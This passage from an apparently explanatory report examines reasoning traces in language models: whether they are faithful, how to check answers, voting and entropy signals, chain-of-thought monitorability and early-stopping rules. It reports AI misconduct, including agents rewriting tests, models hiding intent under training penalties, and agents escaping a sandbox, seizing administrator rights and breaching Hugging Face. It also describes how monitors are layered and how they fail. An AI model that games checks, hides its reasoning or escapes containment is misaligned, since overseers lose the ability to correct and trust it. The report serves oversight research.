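Counting identical items is an extreme case, because a note such as "50 so far" can't be tied to a place in the string. Two models that lost count at about 90 and 115 items managed roughly 300 steps or more on tasks with intermediate values that can be named, such as running totals. A third could count about 350 items but broke down on running totals after 276 updates. Some of the traces were providers' summaries, which may omit steps, and a language model helped classify the traces. The 62 percent shows that fluent checking can accompany a number that the checks never produced, but it is not an estimate for ordinary questions.

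How much the text matters also varies within one model. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into Qwen3-4B's traces while it judged whether requests to a music assistant were harmful or hateful. Activations related to safety shifted for several steps in hard cases, but only slightly and briefly in easy ones. The researchers had defined hard cases as those where a flawed step worsened the model's verdicts, so this definition explains part of the difference.

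### Checking the output directly

If a trace can look sound whether the answer is right or wrong, it makes sense to test the answer without relying on the trace. The simplest test is to check the result directly. For 3(*x* − 2) = 24, substituting the model's answer of 8 gives 18, so that answer is wrong, while substituting 10 gives 24. This works whenever checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with equations, schedules and many puzzles, but essays and forecasts can't be checked this way.

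The deployer can also check some answers by running code. If the answer is a program, the deployer can run it on cases with known results, although passing these tests proves little about other cases. If the answer is a number, a separate program can compute it independently. For the five friends at a round table, a short program can list all 120 orders, treat rotations as the same and count 24. But if the model that misread the question also writes the program, the program may also count rotations as different orders and confirm the wrong answer of 120.

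A reviewer can check a factual answer against sources. The check is only as reliable as the source, and the reviewer needs one that the model didn't repeat, because a widespread misconception will appear in many places.

A check can also do harm if the deployer lets it replace answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) defines a rescue as the replacement of a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression as the reverse. Suppose a check changes 100 answers out of 1,000, with 50 rescues, 30 regressions and 20 changes from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but 30 users who would have received a right answer now get a wrong one.

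Asking the same model to verify its work carries this risk. Li, Yang and colleagues added a prompt telling models to verify each step. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10 to 62.5 percent, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a logic test fell from 87.5 to 65 percent. Each test had only 40 questions, but the fall is large enough to justify using such a check to flag answers before trusting it to change them.

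### Measuring agreement between samples

Many questions have no quick external test. For these, the deployer can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. This works even through a closed API, but the model must generate a new trace for each answer.

Self-consistency returns the most frequent answer. If *y*₁ … *y*ₙ are the answers from *n* separate runs with random sampling, the method chooses

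*ŷ* = argmax_*y* Σᵢ **1**[*yᵢ* = *y*],

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If each run independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, the majority of five runs is right 84 percent of the time. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the vote can succeed even when each run is right only 30 percent of the time, provided that the wrong answers are spread over many values. In an early test, 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

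Free-text answers rarely match word for word, so semantic entropy compares their meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out a typical procedure. A small language model estimates whether one answer implies another. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5. If cluster *c* contains a share *p*_c of the *k* samples, the entropy is

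*H* = −Σ_c *p*_c log *p*_c,

and dividing by log *k* puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten samples that fall into clusters of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80, or 0.35 on that scale. Ten samples with the same meaning have an entropy of zero, even if they are all wrong.

That last case is the main weakness of both methods, because a systematic error recurs across samples. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy over five samples separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of only 0.58. Models tend to repeat the misconceptions in that set confidently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a worse result from *Too Consistent to Detect*. When all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.88 for other errors.

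### How agreement performs on reasoning models

Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes this weakness worse. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trace. He sampled eight answers per problem from the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five test sets and computed how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* of the samples are wrong and *n*ₐ of them give the particular wrong answer *a*, this chance is

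*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1).

With four wrong answers, three of them identical, *C* is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average *C* in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning.

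Reasoning also makes errors rarer, which offsets much of the damage. Fewer than half of the samples were right on 14 percent of problems with reasoning on, compared with 37 percent of problems with it off. Across eight models from three families, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning.

Agreement also ranked answers well. The entropy of the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88, depending on the model. It ranked answers slightly less well for the Qwen3 models with reasoning on than with it off, as one would expect if wrong answers coincide more often with reasoning on. On balance, the results support using agreement to flag unreliable answers from reasoning models, but a deployer should not treat a unanimous vote as proof that an answer is correct.

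Hard questions call for the most caution. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question on GPQA-Diamond from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of questions for one model and 66 percent for the other. Average accuracy still rose by three or four points, because gains on other questions outweighed these losses. More worrying for a deployer, the most common answer was right only 53 percent of the time for one model and 29 percent for the other, even in the group of questions with the highest agreement.

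These results complicate the advice in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025), which found that the gains from voting on modern models level off after a few samples and suggested reserving it for difficult problems. On very difficult problems, the most common answer is often wrong, and taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select that wrong answer. Voting helps most with problems that a model usually but not always gets right. A deployer can find these by testing the model on questions with known answers. For multiple-choice questions, the deployer can also shuffle the options between samples, since a model may keep choosing the same position.

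When samples contain the same mistake, extra effort is better put into a check that might not repeat it, such as running code written by another model, calculating by hand or consulting a primary source.

### When an unfaithful trace is still useful

A trace-based flag can work even if the sceptics are right about faithfulness, because it only has to rank wrong answers as more doubtful than right ones. In the counting traces above the models' limits, the median length was about 2,100 tokens for correct traces, 2,700 for traces that returned a wrong number, and 6,400 for traces that returned no number. Length is therefore somewhat informative about the outcome, even though many of the traces never derive the number. Longer strings may account for part of the difference, since they are harder to count and take more tokens to work through.

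Comparisons on other tasks also favour judging the answer without the trace. *Know What You Know* (2026) used distilled DeepSeek-R1 models to compare how well the entropy of the trace and the entropy of the final answer predict errors. The answer's entropy was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.75 for the trace on the smaller model, and 0.74 against 0.70 on the larger.

For models that answer questions about images, the trace can be a better signal of errors than the answer. In *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), the entropy of the trace predicted errors better than the entropy of the answer on both test sets (0.64 compared with 0.55, and 0.77 compared with 0.60). On one of these sets, the model was more confident in "yes" than in "no" regardless of which was right, so greater confidence in the answer went with more false claims about what an image contained.

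The reply therefore justifies the uses that depend on a measured correlation. A deployer can rank answers for review by trace length or token uncertainty, or abandon a trace that scores poorly, without believing its content. The deployer has to keep measuring the correlation on the service's own questions because it may not persist.

Other uses depend on the trace's content, and a correlation can't justify them. A bank that refuses a loan cannot present the trace as the reason unless it has evidence that the stated reason affected the decision. An engineer cannot assume that the first faulty sentence caused a wrong answer. A reviewer should not rely on three successful checks recorded in the trace to release an answer, unless someone has confirmed that such records go with right answers on that kind of question.

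Nwadike and colleagues object that correct answers alone are a poor measure of reasoning, since a model may have memorized a test question or found a shortcut. A single correct answer is just as useful to the customer if the model memorized it. The objection matters more when a deployer uses past accuracy to decide whether to trust the model with new questions, because a shortcut may fail on them. Testing the model on fresh questions with known answers partly addresses this problem without relying on the trace.

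When there is no outside way to check an answer, the deployer can ask the model to include evidence that a reviewer can check. A legal summary can quote the clauses it relies on, and a mathematical answer can include a short proof. The reviewer can then check the quotations or the proof, whether or not they reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

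## The case for keeping the whole trace and limiting who sees it

A reviewer can often check whether an answer is right without the trace, but may need it to learn how the model got there. When a coding agent returns a program that passes every test, the result looks the same whether the agent fixed the fault or rewrote the tests, but the trace may contain a plan to rewrite them. People who value traces for oversight therefore want developers and auditors to have the full text. They oppose trimming the trace or training the model to make the trace look good, and they see little need to show users the raw text.

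### Why a trace can expose misconduct

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known version of this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The group included researchers from the competing companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect useful evidence in a trace. First, models have to write things down to do hard tasks. One pass through the network allows only a fixed number of steps, so a model must use the trace to work through any plan with enough dependent steps. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would need such plans. Second, models often write out reasoning they don't need to, out of habit. In earlier tests, models about to exploit a flaw sometimes wrote "Let's hack" first.

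Neither reason guarantees that the trace will include the incriminating part, and a harmful action that takes little thought may leave no sign there. A clean trace is therefore only weak evidence that a model behaved well, but a written plan to cheat is still a strong reason to investigate. This also answers much of the sceptics' case, because traces that omit most of what produced an answer, as many of Dai and Fan's counting traces did, can still be worth reading for what they contain.

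### Keeping training pressure off the trace

When developers reward a model only for its results, training gives it no incentive to make its trace presentable. The trace can then contain things that training discourages in the answer, which makes it useful for monitoring. That changes if developers score the trace too. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught models to hide their intent.

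Korbak and colleagues also list less obvious kinds of pressure. A penalty on length may lead a model to skip important steps. Training the answer to look good can affect the trace, because the same parameters produce both. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix loopholes may, over several training runs, end up selecting models whose traces reveal less. This last risk is hard to avoid, because a monitor is of little use if developers never act on its findings. Korbak and colleagues would still accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the trace greatly improved a model's behaviour.

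A developer can accidentally let its graders see traces it meant to keep from them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses a case at OpenAI, where the language models that scored results had access to the traces during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

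A stopping rule that cuts traces short during deployment doesn't create this pressure, because the model gets no reward for the shorter text, but a host would create it by later fine-tuning the model on those shortened traces.

### What researchers have measured since 2025

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability and publish the results. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers two easily measured proxies: legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Any capable language model can score both from a standard prompt. However, a trace could score well on both and still omit a bad motive.

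OpenAI tests monitors more directly, by measuring how well they predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. Its study found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they think for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time had not meaningfully reduced monitorability on average. On tasks that the models could manage with less reasoning, however, traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell somewhat. The study also found that a small model at high effort could match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a "monitorability tax". It has since released many of its tests, so other developers can make the same measurements, and has added results to the safety documents of earlier models.

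A related measure, controllability, is how often a model follows instructions about the form of its trace, such as avoiding a particular word. Low scores are reassuring because they suggest that a model would struggle to disguise its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in March 2026, on traces of 10,000 characters. Control also weakened as traces got longer.

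The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were worse. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that, compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra was less monitorable, had more control over its trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes the model's safety documentation as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so longer output does not seem to have removed the problem. Forkast reports that the controllability score rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra, though these scores may not be comparable with the GPT-5.4 score.

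OpenAI notes that its most worrying findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It also reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flags relied on the traces, Astra may have received fewer partly because its traces reveal less. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the trace.

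Astra's design may also weaken the argument from necessity. The model uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, so it can do more sequential computation before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) they were mainly concerned that other companies might follow Astra's example and take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

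### What OpenAI's monitoring has caught

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's investigation is the clearest example of what stored traces make possible. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on August 26, describes how staff went back through traces from training and found a run in which agents had increasingly probed the systems around them. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds had risen sharply.

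One of the agents had to publish a post with a specified update time, but its tools had no function for setting it. The agent gained administrator rights and changed the time, and training rewarded it for completing the task. A grader that saw only the finished post would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI extended its monitoring in several steps:

- On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a monitor for a long-running internal model. It can pause a session and alert the user.
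- On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that monitoring was compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, the requirement covered all use with tools.
- On August 26, the incident report set the goal of covering every workload in which a model is connected to tools.
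- On September 3, with Astra's release, OpenAI extended monitoring to all tool-using work in the model's external deployment.
- On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes the system's several layers. Activation probes screen the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to a second model, which reviews the recent reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer finds a problem, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and serious cases go to staff. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that the reviewer also receives a random 5 percent of the activity the probes cleared, to check for anything they missed.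 In August, OpenAI estimated the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computation it was monitoring.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This is favourable evidence, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. The monitors also read actions, not only reasoning, so the replay doesn't show how much the traces contributed. A new incident in September was a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

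An alert also has to lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the company failed to act on several warnings. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misconduct in one trace is much easier than running a useful alarm across millions. A monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless traces would raise 1,000 false alerts per million. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after the most serious alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

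### Why users need not see the raw text

If users could see reasoning traces, many more people could notice and report problems, but Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against showing them. A developer that publishes every trace has legal and reputational reasons to make the traces look safe, and may start training the model to produce traces that do. Limiting who sees the traces therefore helps keep them reliable as evidence.

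Limiting who sees the trace is also safer because a trace can contain harmful material even when the answer does not. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 41,000 prompts each, drawn largely from collections of harmful requests. Two language models scored the trace and the answer from 1 to 5 on each of twenty safety principles. A case counted as a "leak" if the trace scored at least 4 on some principle while the answer scored below 4 on all of them. In one leak, a model considered practical details of a poisoning before it refused to help.

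Leak rates ranged from 0.02 percent (about 8 prompts) for gpt-oss-20b to 3.05 percent (about 1,250 prompts) for DeepMath-Zero-7B. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.06 percent. Most leaks came from a few small models. Rates should be lower on a service with mostly harmless traffic. For closed models that return summaries, the scores may understate what the raw traces contain.

The reverse case, a safe-looking trace followed by an unsafe answer, was more common than a leak for six of the fifteen models, although some of these differences are only a few prompts. A monitor therefore has to check the answer as well as the trace.

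Traces can also repeat private information. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether two drugs interact and attaches a patient's record. The answer may be one sentence, while the trace repeats the patient's name, diagnoses and medication. Anyone who can read the trace can then see part of the record, and a deployer that deletes the record on request must also delete the trace. *Chain of Risk* included privacy among its principles but did not find it among the areas of highest risk. Because its prompts were mostly harmful requests, this is weak evidence about services that process personal documents.

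Providers also have a commercial reason to withhold traces. A competitor that collected a company's traces could train its own model on them, much as DeepSeek trained the distilled versions of R1. Withholding the traces protects the provider's investment but does nothing for the customer, so the risk of copying is a poor reason to refuse access to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

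### What customers get and what a summary leaves out

Anyone who hosts an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss, can store its full traces. As of 2026, customers using OpenAI's or Anthropic's hosted models, or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receive at most a summary. Before relying on summaries for an investigation, a customer should find out whether the provider keeps the full trace, for how long, and who could obtain it after an incident.

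A summary can outline a solution accurately and still omit what a monitor needs. In the ticket example, a fair summary would be "The price rises to 100 euros and then falls by 25 percent to 75." It leaves out the part of the trace suggesting that the two changes might cancel. Summaries may also drop the hedging, abandoned plans and repeated checks used in scores that flag doubtful answers. A provider that removes unsafe text from its summaries protects users, but it also removes the text that a safety monitor has to detect.

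A host can measure this loss with an open-weight model by summarizing a set of full traces, running the same monitor on both versions and counting the warnings that disappear. Until someone has measured the loss for a given type of summary, deployers should treat such summaries as explanations for users, not as a substitute for the log.

### Access for outside auditors

If only the developer can read the traces, outsiders have to trust its account of them. OpenAI has begun to give a few organizations limited access. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days working at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

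A separate pilot review of the monitoring system, between July 21 and August 11, had stricter terms. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two evaluators were accompanied on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several flaws, gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

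On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a longer programme. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), reports that the assessors can get access to resources including monitoring systems and training data. Under its agreement with one of them, Apollo Research, OpenAI may redact confidential information but may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it provides less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

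These arrangements show that a developer can let outsiders examine sensitive material without publishing it. An ordinary deployer can apply the same principle on a smaller scale by having an automated monitor scan every trace and letting staff open only flagged traces and a random sample.

### What a monitor loses when a trace stops early

A deployer can stop a trace early and still keep all of it. If a rule ends the trace at token 600, the answer can depend only on those 600 tokens and the original input, so the log can include all the reasoning text the model had when it answered. If the model instead writes 2,000 tokens and the deployer stores only 600, the log lacks text that may have influenced the answer.

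Stopping a trace early does remove evidence that a monitor could use, however. In the Python example, a rule that stopped at 90 percent confidence would have shown an investigator DeepSeek-R1's mistake but not that the model could recognize it. Fang and colleagues also found errors easier to detect from later steps than from earlier ones. OpenAI's finding that longer thinking improves monitorability is consistent with this, although it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from text written after the answer has settled. A stopped trace may also justify its answer less fully.

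The conflict is strongest for agents. Reasoning rarely changed which tool Qwen3-4B chose, but a tool call can delete a file or send a payment. If the host skips the trace, the log will record the action without the model's stated reason for it. OpenAI has extended its monitoring mainly to tasks that involve tools. A deployer could reasonably stop reasoning early when the model only answers questions and let it finish before consequential actions.

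More reasoning is not always safer. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, agents were more likely to join an unauthorized message board when OpenAI gave them more reasoning tokens. This happened on very hard tasks, including 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved. The result is evidence for limiting how long an agent keeps trying, but it doesn't show that cutting the reasoning before each action would help.

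A host that stops traces early can let a random 5 percent run to the end. If early stopping normally saves 40 percent of tokens, this reduces the saving to 38 percent. The host can then cut copies of these traces where the early-stopping rule would have ended them, run the monitor on both versions, and see which warnings appear only with the full traces.

The log should also record how each trace ended. For the round-table question, where a threshold of 0.80 stopped the model at a wrong answer, an entry could contain the following.

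| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| How the trace ended | Stopped by a rule |
| Stopping point | Token 600, third check |
| Rule and threshold | Confidence in a trial answer, 0.80 |
| Score at each check | 0.41, 0.58, 0.83 |
| Trial answers | 25, 120, 120 |
| Text added by the software | End-of-thinking marker |
| Versions | Model, prompt and stopping rule |

With this entry, an investigator can see that the answer only just passed the threshold and that the previous check scored 0.58. The host can then search for other answers that barely passed and run those questions again without the rule. Recording the added text matters because some rules insert words such as "Wait" or "Final Answer:", which a reader could otherwise mistake for the model's own.

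The host can also restart the model from the stopping point to see what it might have written. With random sampling, each continuation may differ, so a continuation is evidence of how the model tends to reason but can't establish what it would have written on that occasion.

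## Does stopping early lose correct answers?

Most of the evidence that stopping rules keep correct answers comes from the rules' developers. When Nguyen and colleagues independently compared ten published rules, most of the rules lost correct answers. The size of the loss depended on the rule, the task and the model.

### Ten rules on the same traces

A model writes a different trace each time it runs, which makes separate tests of stopping rules hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues therefore generated one full trace per question and replayed it to test the rules. At each possible stopping point, the rules could use only the text so far. When a rule triggered a stop, the model wrote a new final answer from that point.

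They used five open models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b at high effort, and an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Of the eight test sets, five covered mathematics and science, one (LiveCodeBench) consisted of programming problems, and two (TruthfulQA and HaluEval) tested whether models avoid false claims.

A rule's cost, *C*, includes the tokens used for checks as well as the trace and the final answer.

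For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues built a hindsight oracle that picks, for each question, the smallest token limit from a fixed set at which the model answers correctly. Nobody could deploy it because it needs the correct answers, but it indicates how much room there is for improvement.

The oracle was more accurate than full reasoning because it can pick a correct answer that the model later abandons. It also benefits from luck, since every limit gives the model another try. If a model guessed at random on a yes-or-no question at three limits, at least one guess would be right 87.5 percent of the time. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so the oracle's lead there probably overstates what a better rule could achieve.

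The efficiency score, Target-Integrated Token Efficiency (TITE), combines accuracy and cost:

TITE = *G* · *E*, with *G* ≈ (*a* − *a*₀) / (*a*_H − *a*₀) and *E* = min(1, *C*_H / *C*).

Here *a* is the stopping rule's accuracy, *a*₀ is the accuracy without reasoning, and *a*_H and *C*_H are the oracle's accuracy and cost. *G* is limited to values between 0 and 1. If a model scores 40 percent without reasoning, 75 percent with the stopping rule and 90 percent with the oracle, *G* is 0.70. If the rule uses 2,000 tokens and the oracle uses 1,000, *E* is 0.5 and TITE is 0.35.

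The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b. The two rules not described earlier are Statistical Early Exit, which uses measures of uncertainty, and CoDE-Stop, which follows changes in confidence.

| gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics and science | TITE | Code | TITE | Factual questions | TITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 89.4% | | 62.4% | | 70.3% | |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | | 51.0% | | 61.1% | |
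| No reasoning | 38.1% | | 38.5% | | 53.6% | |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4% | 0.191 | 51.4% | 0.038 | 60.9% | 0.060 |
| PUMA | 79.9% | 0.278 | not tested | | 60.5% | 0.110 |
| DEER | 77.3% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.074 | 59.4% | 0.095 |
| EntroCut | 77.3% | 0.380 | 47.8% | 0.098 | 59.5% | 0.096 |
| Answer Convergence | 74.1% | 0.289 | not tested | | 60.9% | 0.084 |
| DynaSor | 70.9% | 0.286 | not tested | | 61.0% | 0.068 |
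| DTSR | 70.4% | 0.281 | 46.4% | 0.141 | 60.0% | 0.086 |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1% | 0.216 | 45.8% | 0.104 | 60.2% | 0.119 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1% | 0.254 | 42.4% | 0.073 | 59.3% | 0.101 |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0% | 0.089 | 41.0% | 0.051 | 54.9% | 0.036 |

In mathematics and science, only Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning, and it behaved much like having no stopping rule. Its TITE of 0.191 is therefore a rough baseline for letting the model finish. DEER doubled that score but lost 5.1 points of accuracy, or about 6 percent of the model's correct answers. A deployer who can't accept such a loss should first rule out the stopping rules that lose too much accuracy, and use TITE only to compare the rest.

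Stopping when most of the rules agreed didn't solve the problem. It reached 78.2 percent accuracy on the same questions, with a TITE of 0.337.

The same rule can be almost harmless for one model and costly for another, as DEER's results show.

| Change in accuracy with DEER, in points | Mathematics and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5.1 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
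| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | −3.4 | −1.7 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.1 | −8.5 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −11.6 | −5.4 | −10.4 |

These results may understate how well early stopping would work in a well-tuned deployment. The rules that need no training ran at their default settings, which their developers had chosen for other models. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration on mathematics problems only. Nagle and colleagues, who developed TERMINATOR, had trained it on mathematics, science and code, and reported the best trade-off between accuracy and length in 14 of 16 comparisons. The retrained version's collapse shows that the method is hard to transfer, but it doesn't refute the original results.

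### Code and factual questions

On code, no rule had a TITE above 0.15 for any model except Gemma, partly because a short trial answer in code is mostly boilerplate. Nguyen and colleagues gave the rules longer trial answers on code and slightly lowered their thresholds. They left out rules that need complete trial programs, because generating one at every check would take too much compute.

PUMA, one of the rules they left out, has the best published results on code. In tests by its developers, Min and colleagues, it saved 18 to 19 percent of the tokens on LiveCodeBench and lost 0.5 points of accuracy with one model and 1.5 with the other. The developers first had to raise its repetition threshold from 0.35 to 0.50. DEER lost 7.6 points with one of the same models. Early stopping may therefore work on code, though the savings are modest and there is still no independent test.

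Reasoning improves accuracy less on factual questions. For gpt-oss-20b, full reasoning raised accuracy by 7.5 points over no reasoning, compared with 44.3 points in mathematics and science. Much of the low TITE on factual questions comes from stopping rules that let the model keep reasoning when it hardly helps.

Stopping a trace partway can also give lower accuracy than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B answered 52.4 percent of the factual questions correctly without reasoning, 56.9 percent with full reasoning and 46.5 percent when DEER stopped the reasoning early. A deployer who saw this pattern would do better to turn reasoning off or let it finish.

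Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 early on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its accuracy, which seems to conflict with this finding. But they used a far larger model, a probe trained for the purpose and questions that mostly test recall. Early confidence may also be misplaced more often on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

### Stops that come before a correction

A stopping rule can fail by stopping the model too early, before it has found the right answer, or too late, after it has found that answer and then abandoned it. Nguyen and colleagues classified these failures for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B and found that most rules failed mainly by stopping too early.

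Min and colleagues measured the harm from stopping early by comparing the answer at each stop with the answer at the end of the same trace. They forced an answer after every step of full traces from five models on five test sets, then found the first step at which each of two common signals would have ended the trace. If the answer there was wrong, they checked whether the model corrected it later.

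| Signal | First stops with a wrong answer | Share of those that the full trace corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.95 | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| Three matching answers in a row | 64.1% | 54.8% |

Together, these figures suggest that about 19 of every 100 confidence-based stops, and 35 of every 100 agreement-based stops, give a wrong answer where the full trace would have given a right one. This estimate is rough because the two columns come from different kinds of average. The other wrong stops don't lower accuracy, because the full trace also ended with a wrong answer.

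Stricter settings did not remove the problem either. Min and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench, a set of very hard competition problems. They varied the confidence threshold from 0.93 to 0.97 and the number of matching answers from one to eight, and found no setting that was both safe and efficient.

However, the test checks for a stop after every step, which gives each signal many chances to trigger by mistake. DEER checks only when the model writes "Wait". In the same paper's main tests, DEER scored 57.9 percent with that 7-billion-parameter model and 81.3 percent with Qwen3-30B, compared with 58.0 and 81.7 percent for full reasoning. Answer Convergence, which checks after every sentence, scored 35.1 and 23.2 percent. How often a rule checks may therefore matter as much as the signal it uses.

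Qwen3-30B, the strongest of the five models, would have benefited most from continuing to reason. It would have corrected 57 percent of its wrong answers from confidence-based stops and 66 percent of those from agreement-based stops. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 would have corrected only 29 percent of its wrong answers from confidence-based stops. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models can safely stop sooner.

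### Right answers lost by further reasoning

Letting a model continue can also do harm if it abandons a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model keeps writing but its answer stays right, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches a right answer but ends with a wrong one. They forced the model to answer at the end of every line of the trace and looked for the first correct answer.

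Most of the tests used models that answer questions about images, but two language-only comparisons gave similar results. Qwen3 ended with the right answer on 55.8 percent of GPQA questions, but gave a correct forced answer at some point in the trace on 77.9 percent. The difference, 22.1 percent, is the harmful rate. On AIME 2025 the harmful rate was 33.3 percent, though that competition has only 30 problems.

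Caldarella and colleagues used a second model to classify 4,842 of these lost answers from the image tests. Most were lost through faulty logic or through misreading the image on a second look. Calculation errors were less common. In one example, a model first gave the correct angle of 65 degrees, then worked out that 2*x* was 23 and concluded that *x* was 61.

The main weakness of this measure is that it counts a problem as solved after a single correct forced answer. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, and a model that changes its guess several times among four options may reach the right one by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained the result, multiple-choice questions would be affected most, but harmful overthinking affected 11 percent of solved multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of solved free-form ones. This is a reasonable point, although the free-form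 questions may also have been harder.

Nguyen and colleagues accounted for luck more directly. They chose stopping points at random and generated eight answers at each to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly at that point. They then compared the drops in this estimate with those that random sampling alone would produce if longer reasoning never lowered that chance. The observed drops were larger by 1.2 percentage points on average, and by as much as 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

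Further reasoning therefore undoes some right answers. The excess drop measures average changes in probability, while a harmful rate counts questions, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, the small excess drop suggests that many of the right answers Caldarella and colleagues count as lost were ones the model never gave reliably.

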